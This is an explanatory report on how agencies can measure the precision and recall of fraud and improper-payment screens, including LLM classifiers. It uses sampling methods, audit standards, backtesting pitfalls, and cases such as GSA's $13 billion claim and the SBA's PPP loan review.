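Rates for individual programs do exist for improper payments. Agencies estimated $186 billion in such payments for fiscal year 2025, across 64 programs, according to GAO's *Improper Payments*. About 82 percent of the money was overpayments. The rates vary widely:

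| Program | Estimated improper-payment rate, fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|
| Medicaid | 6.1% |
| Medicare Fee-for-Service | 6.6% |
| Head Start, which funds early education | 10.3% |
| Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (food aid) | 10.9% |
| Federal-state unemployment insurance | 14.9% |
| Earned Income Tax Credit | 32.7% |
| Shuttered Venue Operators Grant, a pandemic program | 68.9% |

Fraud rates differ partly because programs check recipients differently. Officials from several inspector general offices told GAO that fraud tends to be much more common where applicants certify their own eligibility than where someone else verifies it. GAO also lists new programs, rapid changes in funding and poorly trained eligibility staff as risk factors. Two contracting programs of the same size can also have different rates if one awards contracts competitively and the other often buys from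 a single source.

Improper-payment rates can vary just as much within a program. *CMS Issues CERT Medicare Claims Error Rate for 2025*, by the nursing-home trade association AHCA/NCAL, gives a rate of 11.8 percent for skilled nursing facilities, compared with 6.55 percent for Medicare Fee-for-Service as a whole. The rate for skilled nursing facilities was 17.2 percent a year earlier. An agency that used last year's rate for this year's claims would overestimate the precision of its flags.

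CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, notes in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) that none of these figures is a fraud rate. GAO explains that reviewers may check whether a document is present but not be equipped to detect a forgery. The improper-payment estimates also cover only some programs. For these reasons, GAO's fraud estimate can exceed the total improper-payment estimate for 2022, $247 billion, even though every fraudulent payment is improper.

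### A share of dollars is not a share of awards

The precision of a classifier that flags awards depends on the share of awards that are bad. Agencies calculate the improper-payment rate by dividing improper dollars by all dollars paid, so even a perfectly accurate rate for the right program would be the wrong prevalence to use in Bayes' rule.

Consider a program with 800 awards of $25,000 and 200 awards of $400,000, worth $100 million in total. Suppose 4 percent of the money, or $4 million, is improper. This could happen in very different ways:

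| Where the $4 million lies | Bad awards, of 1,000 | Prevalence | Precision at 90% recall and 95% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 large awards, wholly improper | 10 | 1% | 15% |
| 160 small awards, wholly improper | 160 | 16% | 77% |
| A 4 percent overcharge on every award | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

The dollar rate is the same in all three rows. The third row is extreme, but partial errors are common. *Federal Improper Payments Total $186 Billion in FY 2025*, from the budget research group CRFB, notes that in most overpayments and underpayments, only a small fraction of the payment is improper. In programs with many partial errors, the share of payments with an error can be well above the share of dollars that are improper, though it can be well below where a few huge frauds account for most of the loss.

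To count cases, an agency must also decide what qualifies as a case. In the death-record match that Thomas described, the share of suspicious recipients is about 0.4 percent if every reported death qualifies, but about 0.05 percent if only deaths before enrollment do. A screen with 90 percent recall and 95 percent specificity would have a precision of about 7 percent under the first definition and about 1 percent under the second.

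An agency that has not yet measured prevalence by reviewing a random sample of its own awards can calculate precision for a range of plausible prevalence rates. If flags would be good enough for their purpose at 10 percent prevalence but useless at 1 percent, the agency needs to review the sample before it relies on them.

### Screening only high-risk awards

People who work with fraud screens may object that nobody looks for fraud in a random pile of awards. Investigators start with groups that they already have reason to suspect, such as new recipients or contracts awarded without competition, and fraud in those groups may not be rare. This is a good reason to target a screen. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 awards belong to a high-risk group that contains half of the bad ones:

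| | Awards | Bad awards | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk group | 5,000 | 500 | 450 | 225 | 66.7% |
| All other awards | 95,000 | 500 | 450 | 4,725 | 8.7% |
| Whole portfolio | 100,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% |

Screening only the high-risk group removes 95 percent of the false flags, and two out of three of the remaining flags are correct. But it also misses the 450 bad awards that the classifier would have caught elsewhere, so it now finds 45 percent of all bad awards.

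The 66.7 percent assumes that the classifier works as well in the high-risk group as in the whole portfolio, and it may not. Sound awards in that group tend to look like bad ones, which is why they were selected. If the agency has already selected contracts that had no competition, and the classifier flags contracts partly for the same reason, the flag repeats evidence the agency has already used. Specificity within the group might then be 85 percent instead of 95. The classifier would make 675 false flags instead of 225, and precision would fall to 40 percent.

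An agency that screens a high-risk group therefore needs to measure precision on reference labels from that group. It should also check that fraud is more common in the group than in the rest of the portfolio, since a group that looks suspicious may have the same prevalence. If officials later extend the screen to all awards, the precision they measured in the group no longer applies. In the example, precision would be 8.7 percent for the newly added awards.

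## Sampling flagged and unflagged awards to measure errors

The calculations for the portfolio of 100,000 awards assumed that the classifier's recall and specificity were known. A real agency initially knows only that the classifier flagged 5,850 awards and did not flag the other 94,150. To estimate recall and specificity, it has to draw random samples from both groups and have reviewers assign a reference label to each sampled award.

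Reviewing only the flagged awards would leave recall unknown. Suppose reviewers confirm that 900 of the 5,850 flagged awards are bad. If the unflagged awards include another 100 bad ones, the classifier has found 90 percent of the total, but if they include 9,000, it has found about 9 percent.

Financial auditors face the same problem when a company leaves bills out of its books. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard for audits of US public companies, explains that auditors can't detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. They have to sample from a source that includes the omitted items, such as the payments the company made later. Likewise, finding the awards that a spending classifier missed requires sampling the unflagged ones.

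Federal guidance has not always accounted for this limit. OMB's *M-18-20*, the 2018 rules for estimating improper payments, described a method in which software searches all the data for suspect payments and staff then investigate those. It called this a "computer-assisted census" and treated a census as free of sampling error. In the example, an agency using this method would report 900 bad awards with no margin of error and never learn of the other 100. If its classifier caught only 450, it would report 450, again with no margin of error. OMB replaced these rules in 2021.

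### Drawing and weighting two samples

A simple random sample of 600 awards would represent the portfolio fairly but waste reviewers' effort, because only about 35 of the awards would be flagged and about six would have the problem. A stratified sample divides the portfolio into groups and samples each at its own rate. Here the agency draws 200 flagged and 400 unflagged awards. Its reviewers confirm the problem in 30 of the flagged awards and find nothing wrong with the unflagged ones.

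Each reviewed award represents many unreviewed awards in its stratum, so its weight is the number of awards in the stratum divided by the number sampled.

| Stratum | Awards | Sampled | Weight | Bad awards found | Estimated bad awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,850 | 200 | 29.25 | 30 | 878 |
| Not flagged | 94,150 | 400 | 235.4 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated precision is 15 percent. Another random sample would have given a somewhat different figure, so the agency should report a range. For a share that isn't close to 0 or 100 percent, the usual margin at 95 percent confidence is:

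margin = 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) / sample size)

The margin of error here is 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or about 5 percentage points. Precision is therefore probably between 10 and 20 percent, which means about 590 to 1,170 of the flags are correct. If the agency repeated the sampling many times, about 95 percent of the ranges it calculated would contain the true precision. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would require a sample of about 540 flags.

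The weights matter most when a missed case turns up. If the reviewers had found one bad award among the 400 unflagged ones, it would have stood for about 235 awards, and the estimated recall would have been 878 out of 1,113, or 79 percent. Ignoring the weights would have given 30 out of 31, or 97 percent.

The AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, lets auditors treat an error as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work has made them highly certain that it doesn't represent the rest. This is also a good rule for officials who want to dismiss a case that a classifier missed as a fluke. The case may be the only one of its kind, but the other unflagged awards may include different unusual cases that the classifier also missed.

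When a reviewer wrongly fails a sound award in the unflagged sample, that mistake is scaled up just as a real miss would be. If reviewers wrongly fail 1 percent of sound awards, they will report about four bad ones in the unflagged sample, which scale up to more than 900 missed cases that don't exist. Double labeling is therefore most valuable for unflagged awards, although an agency short of reviewers will be inclined to reserve it for flagged ones.

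### When the sample finds nothing

Reviewers found no bad awards in the sample of 400 unflagged ones, and for a share of zero the formula above gives a margin of zero. That margin is wrong, because a sample of 400 can easily miss a rare problem. The agency needs to know how common bad awards could be without any showing up in the sample.

If a share *p* of the unflagged awards is bad, one random draw comes up clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* draws all come up clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is very nearly exact when the sample is a small part of the stratum. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would happen only 5 percent of the time:

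(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It matches an example in the PCAOB's standard, in which an auditor who tests 60 items and finds no deviations may conclude that the risk of a true deviation rate above 5 percent (3/60) is acceptably low.

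For the 400 clean awards, the upper limit is 0.75 percent. That is about 706 of the 94,150 unflagged awards, so recall could be as low as 878 / (878 + 706), or 55 percent. If the number of correct flags were also at the bottom of its range, recall would be about 45 percent, though both estimates are unlikely to be that far off.

Although the classifier has missed 100 awards in this portfolio, a sample of 400 awards would contain none of them about 65 percent of the time.

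The percentage of unflagged awards sampled, which is less than half a percent for a sample of 400, has almost no effect on the precision of the estimate. PCAOB lists the number of items in the population as having "virtually no effect on sample size" unless the population is very small. If reviewers find no missed awards in a sample of 400, the upper limit on the rate of missed awards is about 0.75 percent, whether the sample comes from 10,000 awards or 10 million. However, the same rate represents more missed awards in a larger portfolio.

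The table uses 878 correct flags throughout. To support a recall of 90 percent, the agency must show that the classifier missed no more than about 98 awards (878 / 9), or 0.104 percent of the unflagged awards. By the rule of three, that requires reviewing about 2,900 unflagged awards and finding none that the classifier should have flagged.

| Unflagged awards reviewed | Bad awards found | Upper limit on missed awards | Lowest plausible recall |
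|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 706 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 282 | 76% |
| 2,900 | 0 | 97 | 90% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 243 | 78% |

The last row is the most realistic. If a classifier misses 100 awards, a sample of 3,000 should contain about three bad ones, and the agency could then claim only that recall is probably above 78 percent. The chance that 2,900 reviews of the same classifier would find no bad awards is about 5 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of a sample with no bad awards, the classifier could miss only about seven in the whole portfolio, which is a recall of 99 percent. An agency that promises to demonstrate 90 percent recall therefore needs either a classifier with recall well above 90 percent or a much larger sample.

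At two hours per file, 3,000 reviews would take one person three years. The agency can get a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews by dividing the unflagged awards again, into near misses and the rest. A near miss is an award that one of several reworded prompts flagged but the official prompt did not. Suppose there are 10,000 near misses, and they contain 80 of the 100 missed cases. Spreading the 3,000 reviews evenly over all unflagged awards gives a standard error (how much an estimate varies from sample to sample) of about 56 missed awards. Reviewing 1,200 near misses and 1,800 others cuts it to about 39, about as much as doubling the number of evenly spread reviews would.

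The agency makes a separate estimate for each group and adds the results, as the PCAOB requires of auditors who divide a population this way. It has to sample the other 84,150 awards too, because the assumption that misses are unlikely there also needs testing.

### What audit standards require

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for most other financial audits in the country. Its standard on sampling, AU-C 530, defines audit sampling as examining less than the whole population in a way the auditor expects to be representative. *Characteristics of Audit Sampling*, a chapter of the AICPA's guide for practitioners, says that a sample is representative if its selection is free from bias. Sample size therefore doesn't determine whether a sample is representative.

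Auditors also choose items by judgment. In the guide's example, a company has bought $2 million worth of equipment and buildings, with $1.6 million spent on five large purchases and the rest on 400 small ones. The auditor might examine all five large purchases and then decide whether to sample the others. Checking the five is sensible, but it isn't sampling, so it gives the auditor no basis for estimating errors in the other 400. Reviewing only flagged awards is also a judgmental selection, which works well for finding bad awards but not for estimating how many there are.

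M-18-20 allowed an agency assessing a program's risk to review a sample of the program's riskiest segment and project the result to the whole program. An agency that did this with the flags in the example would apply the 15 percent rate to all 100,000 awards and report 15,000 bad ones, 15 times the true number. But OMB labeled the method non-statistical and meant it only for deciding whether a program needed a proper estimate.

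Neither AU-C 530 nor AS 2315 requires statistical sampling. Auditors may select items nonrandomly if they expect the sample to be representative, although the PCAOB notes that such a sample will ordinarily be at least as large as an efficient statistical one. This flexibility is reasonable for auditors because they combine the sample with other evidence about the same accounts. A classifier's recall figure usually relies on the sample alone, and nobody can calculate its margin of error without random selection. The GAO's Yellow Book similarly treats statistical sampling as generally the stronger evidence when government auditors need a representative sample, and allows targeted selection when they do not.

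Agencies estimate their improper payments under Appendix C of OMB Circular A-123. The 2018 version set a target margin of error of plus or minus 3 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. The current version, OMB's *M-21-19*, sets no fixed margin. It treats a plan as statistically valid if it produces an estimate and a confidence interval, and it lets the agency and its statistician choose the interval. OMB (2026) rewrote the main circular in March but kept Appendix C in effect. CIGIE, the council of federal inspectors general, also relies on Appendix C in its guide to reviewing agencies' compliance.

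Meeting either version would prove little about a rare problem. For the share of bad awards in the example, the old target would require a sample of only about 42 awards, which would contain no bad awards about two-thirds of the time. Under the current version, an agency can comply even if its confidence interval is too wide to be useful. Appendix C also doesn't require the sampling plan to measure fraud, so an agency can't cite its improper-payment estimate as validation of its fraud flags.

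The standards are more helpful on missing files. PCAOB has auditors ask whether their conclusion would change if every item they could not examine were wrong. Suppose the reviewers confirm 30 of the 200 flags but can't get the records for another 20. Precision in the sample is then somewhere between 15 and 25 percent. If they also can't get records for four of the 400 unflagged awards, and all four are bad, those four represent about 940 missed cases and recall falls to 48 percent. Replacing the missing awards with ones whose files are easy to find would hide this uncertainty, and would bias the sample if bad awards tend to have bad paperwork.

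### Counting awards and counting dollars

The samples described so far are attribute samples, in which reviewers mark each award yes or no and the result is a share of awards. That suits precision and recall, but an agency may also want to know how much money is at stake.

Monetary-unit sampling treats each dollar as a sampling unit. *Audit sampling*, a guide from the international accountancy body ACCA, gives the example of a $50 balance, which contains 50 units. Auditors select dollars at random and examine the item each one belongs to, so they are more likely to examine large items.

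Suppose a program has 800 awards of $25,000 and 200 awards of $400,000, worth $100 million in total. An attribute sample of 100 awards would contain about 80 small ones and 20 large ones, together worth $10 million. If the agency instead selected every millionth dollar, it would get about 20 small awards and 80 large ones, worth $32.5 million. Each selected dollar represents $1 million of spending. If one falls in a $400,000 award with a $40,000 overcharge, 10 percent of that award is wrong, so it adds $100,000 to the estimated total overcharge.

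The agency can still estimate the number of bad awards from this sample if it weights each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. A selected $25,000 award represents 40 awards, and a $400,000 award represents 2.5. But a handful of small awards would account for most of the estimate, so an attribute sample is better for measuring recall. Monetary-unit sampling is also poor at finding underpayments, because the less the agency paid on an award, the less likely the award is to be selected.

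Inspectors general use samples to decide how much to ask recipients to repay. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed 100 claims from VNS Health, a home health provider, in an audit released in March 2026. According to Home Health Line, a trade publication, 12 claims broke billing and coding rules, four broke the rule on face-to-face encounters and two did not meet plan-of-care requirements. Up to 18 percent of the claims had an error, but the overpayments came to $12,606 of the $278,147 paid, or 4.5 percent.

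Applying 4.5 percent to the $191 million that VNS received in the period would give about $8.7 million, but the inspector general estimated nearly $3 million. Most of the difference is probably because the office normally uses the lower limit of a 90 percent confidence interval, which should fall below the true total about 95 percent of the time. Fallon Health Weinberg, a health plan that audits its own providers, also demands repayment of only a lower limit and describes this as a benefit to the provider. VNS still rejected the inspector general's recommendations and agreed to repay only part of the overpayments found in the sample.

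Whether an agency should use the lower limit, the central estimate, or the upper limit depends on its purpose. When it asks a recipient to return money, the lower limit is fair because the recipient shouldn't pay for the uncertainty in the agency's sample. The central estimate is better for budgeting for losses. If the agency wants to assure Congress that little fraud got past the classifier, it should report the upper limit on missed cases.

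### Correcting the flagged total

The classifier flagged 5.85 percent of the portfolio, but only 1 percent of the awards are bad. If the agency knows the classifier's recall and specificity, it can calculate the true share with the Rogan-Gladen correction. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and the adjustment for reviewers' mistakes uses the same algebra:

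prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.0085 / 0.85, which is 1.0 percent.

The formula is unreliable when the problem is rare, because most flags are false and a small error in specificity changes how many of them the formula subtracts. If specificity were 95.5 percent, the same flags would imply a prevalence of 1.6 percent. At 94.5 percent they would imply 0.4 percent, and at 94 percent the estimate would fall below zero. Testing the classifier on 1,000 sound awards would leave specificity uncertain by about 1.4 percentage points in either direction, which is too imprecise for this estimate. An error in recall matters less: if recall were 80 percent instead of 90, the estimate would rise only to 1.1 percent.

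The correction also assumes that the classifier has the same recall and specificity in this portfolio as in the one used to measure them. An agency that takes these figures from a vendor's test set or last year's contracts cannot check that assumption from the flags alone.

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids that assumption. It takes the classifier's average answer over all awards and corrects it with the average error in a random sample that people have labeled:

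estimate = average flag over all awards + average of (label − flag) in the sample

Labels and flags count as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the error for each award is its label minus its flag. In a typical random sample of 2,000 awards from the portfolio, the classifier would miss two bad awards and wrongly flag 99 sound ones. The average error is (2 − 99) / 2,000, or −4.85 percentage points. Adding this to the 5.85 percent of awards flagged across the portfolio gives an estimate that 1.0 percent are bad. Even a very inaccurate classifier doesn't bias this estimate, provided the labels are correct and the labeled awards are a random sample of the same portfolio.

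An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. With this many false flags, using the classifier can make the estimate less precise than ignoring it, because the correction depends on how many false flags happen to fall in the sample. A tuned version of the method reduces this problem by weighting the flags according to how informative they are, here about 0.15 instead of 1. The table compares four ways to estimate the 1 percent prevalence from 2,000 reviews.

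| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random sample, reviewers' labels only | 0.22 |
| Random sample, prediction-powered with raw flags | 0.49 |
| Random sample, prediction-powered and tuned | 0.21 |
| 800 flagged and 1,200 unflagged awards, with weights | 0.12 |

In this example, the flags are far more useful for choosing which awards to review than for adjusting the estimate afterwards. The agency would need to review more than 7,000 awards drawn at random from the whole portfolio to match the precision of the stratified sample.

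Design-based supervised learning, from Naoki Egami and colleagues, combines the two ideas. The analyst decides each award's chance of being reviewed, which may differ between awards, and uses it to correct the classifier's answers:

corrected value = flag + (label − flag) / chance of review

An unreviewed award keeps its flag as its value, 1 if flagged and 0 if not. In the stratified sample of 600, a flagged award had a 200 in 5,850 chance of review, so a false flag that reviewers caught gets a value of 1 − 5,850/200, or −28.25. A correct flag stays at 1. A missed case would get about 235, but reviewers found none. These values make no sense for a single award, but they add up properly. The 5,650 unreviewed flags, 30 confirmed flags and 170 false flags sum to 878, the same total as before.

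For a simple total, the method adds nothing to the weighted sample. It helps with more complicated questions, such as whether contracts awarded without competition are more often bad after allowing for their size. The analyst can put the corrected values into an ordinary regression, whereas raw flags would mix real differences between contracts with differences in how often the classifier errs. In the full method, the analyst can also replace the yes-or-no flag with a prediction from a model trained on the labeled awards, which usually makes the result more precise.

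Like prediction-powered inference, this method needs correct labels but not an accurate classifier. It also requires every award to have a known, nonzero chance of review. If the agency reviews only flagged awards, the others have no chance of review, and the formula cannot correct for classifier errors among them. Reviewers also violate this requirement if they skip long files without reporting it, because the actual chances of review then differ from the recorded ones.

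All these estimates measure the share of awards that a reviewer would fail based on the available records, no matter how many awards the agency samples. For fraud, that share may be well below the true one.

### The $13 billion claim

On August 25, 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, announced that it had uncovered more than $13 billion in suspected contractor fraud since March. GSA credited governmentwide contracting data, public reporting and enforcement information from inspectors general. GSA did not mention AI in the announcement, so there is no basis for attributing the figure to a language model, but a total for suspected fraud needs the same checks whatever tool produced it.

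Outsiders can't carry out those checks yet. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the agency did not name the contractors, give the number of cases or explain how it calculated the sum. The White House still added the agency's estimates to its online ledger of suspected fraud, according to Government Executive's *GSA says it's uncovered 'record-setting' $13B in suspected procurement fraud* (2026).

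The announcement gave no examples but linked to a Breitbart News article with some that Breitbart said came from the agency. Washington Technology's *GSA claims $13 billion in suspected fraud* (2026) traced them to two settlements with the Justice Department:

| Sum | What it represents |
|---|---|
| More than $13 billion | Suspected fraud, calculated by an unpublished method |
| About $117 million | Fraud alleged in the cited cases |
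| About $29 million | What the companies paid to settle |
| $21.3 million | The part of the settlements in which the companies accepted responsibility |

In the smaller settlement, Sierra Nevada Corp. paid $7.75 million over allegations that it had hired a consultant who was still working for the Defense Department. The Justice Department said the settlement was not a finding of liability. In the larger one, Broadway Electric and its subsidiary Cornerstone Contracting admitted to using small businesses as fronts to win contracts reserved for such firms, including those owned by disabled veterans. Two whistleblowers will share $3.7 million of that settlement. Washington Technology found that the cited cases predate the task force behind the announcement, so they are not evidence of what its review can detect.

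The $117 million is about 0.9 percent of the $13 billion. This percentage can't show how much of the total is fraud, because somebody picked these cases as examples rather than sampling them at random. Investigations take years, and some of the other suspected sums may turn out to be fraud. Until someone adjudicates the $13 billion, it is suspected fraud rather than established fraud.

Even a confirmed case may involve a smaller loss than the suspected sum. Broadway and Cornerstone did most of the work on their contracts. The government was deceived about who was doing the work, but it did not necessarily lose the full contract price. Anyone who adds up suspected fraud has to state whether each amount is the contract value, the payments so far or the estimated loss.

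Totals from separate announcements may also overlap. In *GSA claims it found $1.2B in suspected COVID-related contracting fraud*, Robles (2026) reported on a second claim in September. The review announced in August already covered pandemic spending, so adding the $1.2 billion to the earlier $13 billion could count some contracts twice.

The agency could replace the suspected total with an estimate by sampling its own list. It might select 200 of the 13 billion dollars at random, so that each stands for $65 million, and have investigators who did not build the list examine the contracts those dollars belong to. If they found that 30 of the 200 dollars were lost to fraud, the estimate would be about $2 billion, with a range of roughly $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion. That estimate would leave out fraud in contracts that were not on the list. Estimating that fraud would take a second sample, drawn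 from those contracts.

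## Testing against past cases and in live pilots

Reviewing random samples takes months, but most agencies already hold records of earlier investigations. Fraud analysts use these records to backtest a screen by running it on past awards and comparing its flags with what investigators later found. A backtest is quick and cheap, but it can be badly wrong because investigators chose which awards to look into. A live pilot, which runs the screen on new awards, avoids some of these errors but takes longer.

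### How a backtest works

Analysts split the awards by date. They might tune a prompt or train a model on awards from 2021 to 2023, then test it on awards from 2024. A random split would put awards from every year in both sets, so the tool could learn a new fraud scheme from some of the 2024 cases and be tested on others. The test could then overstate how well the tool would detect a new scheme in real use, when it would have no earlier examples of that scheme.

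The tool then ranks the test awards from most to least suspicious. An LLM classifier that answers only yes or no needs a score for this, so the team can ask it for a probability or count how many of ten paraphrased prompts lead it to flag each award. Analysts then calculate "precision at k", the share of the top k awards that are bad, where k is the number the office can investigate. If the office can open 300 files a year, a mistake at rank 5,000 doesn't affect its work.

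A classifier's test result means little without something to compare it with. In one invented example, an agency made 20,000 awards in the test year, of which 200 were wasteful or fraudulent, and its staff can investigate 300.

| How the agency picks 300 awards | Bad awards found | Precision | Share of the 200 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 3 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Simple rule: largest contracts without competition | 36 | 12% | 18% |
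| Current practice: tips and auditors' judgment | 45 | 15% | 22.5% |
| LLM classifier | 60 | 20% | 30% |

Almost any screen finds more bad awards than a random draw. The simple rule is a harder test because the agency could use it instead of the classifier. It costs almost nothing to run, and anyone can check how it works. If the classifier had found 38 bad awards, the agency would have had little reason to buy it.

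It also matters how many bad awards both methods find. Suppose 30 of the 60 bad awards the classifier found are among the 45 that current practice found. Using both methods would find 75 bad awards but would require more investigations. Replacing current practice with the classifier would miss 15 that staff used to catch.

*The payment heterogeneity index* (Christodoulides, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind, using six months of supplier payments from the City of York Council in England. The index is a statistical tool that uses payment amounts, not text, to rank suppliers by how unusual their pattern of amounts is. It produced a shortlist of 12 from 119 suppliers with at least 50 payments each. Ranking by the coefficient of variation, a simple measure of spread (the standard deviation divided by the mean), would have put only four of those 12 on a shortlist of the same length.

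The two methods pick different suppliers, but this comparison doesn't show which method picks better. Christodoulides notes that payment data typically lack confirmed labels for fraud or misconduct. Investigating the eight suppliers that appear only on the first list and the eight that appear only on the second would be a first step toward finding out.

### How past cases mislead

The invented table assumes that somebody knows the true status of all 20,000 awards. A real agency knows the outcome only for the 300 that its staff investigated. Suppose 60 of the classifier's 300 flags fall on those awards, and 30 of the 60 turned out to be bad. Another 30 bad awards are hidden among the 240 flags that nobody has investigated. The measured precision then depends on what the analysts do with those 240:

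| Treatment of the 240 uninvestigated flags | Calculation | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as sound | 30 / 300 | 10% |
| Leave them out | 30 / 60 | 50% |
| Investigate them | 60 / 300 | 20% |

Counting uninvestigated cases as sound makes the classifier look worse than current practice, which had a precision of 15 percent, when the classifier is better. Leaving those cases out makes it look two and a half times as precise as it is. Statisticians call this distortion verification bias, and it is well known in medicine, where doctors rarely order a definitive examination for patients whose screening test was negative.

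Analysts can try to correct the bias by comparing investigated awards with uninvestigated ones that have similar files. This fails when investigators knew something that the files do not contain. For example, a whistleblower may have phoned about one of two contracts with nearly identical paperwork. Suppose half of the contracts that drew a call involve waste or fraud, compared with 2 percent of the others. If investigators examine only the contracts that drew a call, a model trained on their findings will assign a 50 percent risk to any contract with such paperwork. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and more data from the same investigators will not fix it.

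The outcomes of recent awards are also not yet final. GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2025), a report on the Small Business Administration (SBA), notes that Congress extended the time limit for fraud cases over pandemic loans from five years to ten. A loan from 2020 with no conviction today may still lead to one in 2030. Analysts should treat such loans as undecided rather than sound.

After something goes wrong with an award, its file may gain a termination notice, a letter from the inspector general or a corrected invoice. A model that reads the complete file can use these later records to identify the bad award, a problem analysts call leakage. To prevent it, they rebuild each file as it stood on the day the tool would have screened it, which is impossible if the agency's database keeps only the latest version. Running the classifier on both versions shows how much leakage there is. If it flags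 85 of 100 bad awards from the complete files but 55 from the rebuilt ones, the agency should expect it to catch about 55 of every 100 in live use.

Past cases are a less reliable test for LLMs than for older fraud models, because an LLM may have read about a case during training and recognize the company's name. This is most likely with well-documented cases. GAO used Justice Department press releases to help pick ten adjudicated fraud cases for its report on the SBA, which was sensible for studying how fraud got past the agency's controls. An LLM test set built the same way would consist of cases the model has probably read about.

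One check for memorization is to give the model only the recipient's name and the contract number and ask whether the award was fraudulent. If it does better than chance, its training data may have included the cases. Another check is to replace the names, places and dates in each file and run the test again. The replacements have to be consistent, so that rival bidders who shared an address still share one afterwards, because a shared address is evidence of collusion. The cleanest test uses fraud that became public after the model's training ended. Web search has to be off during all of these tests, or the model can look up the verdict.

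Adjudicated cases are still useful for finding gaps in a screen. According to GAO, PRAC concluded that the checks the SBA added in January 2021 would probably have missed typical fraud in the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), because none of them was designed to detect forged documents. PRAC did not need an error rate to reach that conclusion. A backtest that scored only flags would have counted one of GAO's ten cases, from another pandemic loan program, as a success, even though the applicant got $346,600. The screen flagged the application, partly because the tax transcripts were missing, but staff resolved the flags after talking to the applicant and receiving more documents.

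### Random audits

The best remedy for verification bias is to investigate some awards chosen at random. Thomas told Congress that agencies need reliable "ground truth" data for AI tools that look for fraud and improper payments. Random audits are the main way to get such data about awards nobody suspects.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, mostly audits returns that look suspicious, but its National Research Program has long audited randomly selected returns too. The results help the IRS estimate the tax gap, which is the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. They also show what kinds of misreporting the agency's usual selection methods miss.

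Auditors can be wrong even about randomly selected cases. GAO reported that the IRS statistically adjusts its audit results for misreporting that examiners failed to detect. For tax years 2014 to 2016, this adjustment raised the estimate of tax lost to individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. If the adjustment is right, full audits by trained examiners uncovered only about 52 percent of the missing money. The IRS had not analyzed the causes of the undetected part, so the true share could be quite different. Reviewers who spend two hours reading an award file are unlikely to find a larger share of the waste or fraud in it.

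Random audits are also expensive, since most of them examine people who did nothing wrong. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson et al., 2022) treats choosing targeted and random audits as a single problem. The aim is to select returns each year so that the audits both find underpaid tax and support a sound estimate of it across all taxpayers.

In a simple version, the office that can investigate 300 awards could spend 270 investigations on the top of its ranked list and draw the other 30 at random from the remaining 19,730 awards. If the next 30 awards on the list would have included three bad ones, the office would miss about those three each year to make room for the random audits. By the rule of three, 30 clean results rule out only a rate of bad awards above about 10 percent among the remaining awards. If all 150 results were clean after five years, that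 limit would fall to about 2 percent. This is still too loose to prove high recall, but the audits would reveal whether the classifier was missing a very large number of bad awards.

The random audits matter more if the agency retrains its tool on the results of its investigations. If the tool is trained only on awards it ranked highly, the training data will leave out the problems it missed among lower-ranked awards, and each round of training can strengthen the same mistake. In *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection*, the Treasury's tax inspector general (TIGTA) urged the IRS to make better use of audit results and find better ways to evaluate its models' performance. The advice is good, provided that the results include random audits and the IRS keeps them separate from the targeted ones.

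The IRS now has many more such tools to evaluate. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active AI uses at the agency in June 2025, up from 10 reported in August 2022, although 77 were still in development. GAO also reports that the IRS is piloting AI to help choose returns for its research audits. This could make the sample more efficient, but estimates from the audits will be valid only if every return still has a known chance of selection.

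### The pandemic loan screen

The SBA's review of PPP loans is one of the largest tests of automated screening. Starting in August 2020, the agency ran its rules-based tool over 5.1 million loans it had already made. According to GAO, the tool raised at least one alert on about 2 million of them, or 39 percent.

The screen led to the discovery of the $4.7 billion in ineligible or misused loans that Thomas described, which is about 0.9 percent of the roughly $525 billion in PPP loans that the SBA had approved by January 2021. The comparison suggests that an alert by itself was weak evidence, but it doesn't measure the screen's precision, because it compares dollars with loans and because nobody investigated every alert.

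The SBA turned to machine learning to handle 2 million alerts. Its contractor trained a model on past application reviews to identify loans likely to be approved for forgiveness, meaning the borrower would not have to repay. The training labels were therefore earlier reviewers' decisions, not confirmed findings of whether a loan was fraudulent.

The contractor used the model's output to recommend that the SBA forgive about 92,000 flagged loans without a manual review. SBA officials said this let staff concentrate on riskier loans. GAO accepted that the agency had to set priorities but warned that some of the 92,000 loans, which received no further review, could have been fraudulent.

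If investigators had checked 300 randomly chosen loans from the 92,000 and found nothing wrong, the SBA could have said with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 1 percent, or 920 loans, had a problem that its investigators could detect. In POGO's *The Great Pandemic Swindle*, an SBA spokesperson said the agency was manually reviewing "randomly selected loans on an ongoing basis". If the SBA kept those results separate from its reviews of flagged loans, it could use them to estimate what both the rules and the model missed.

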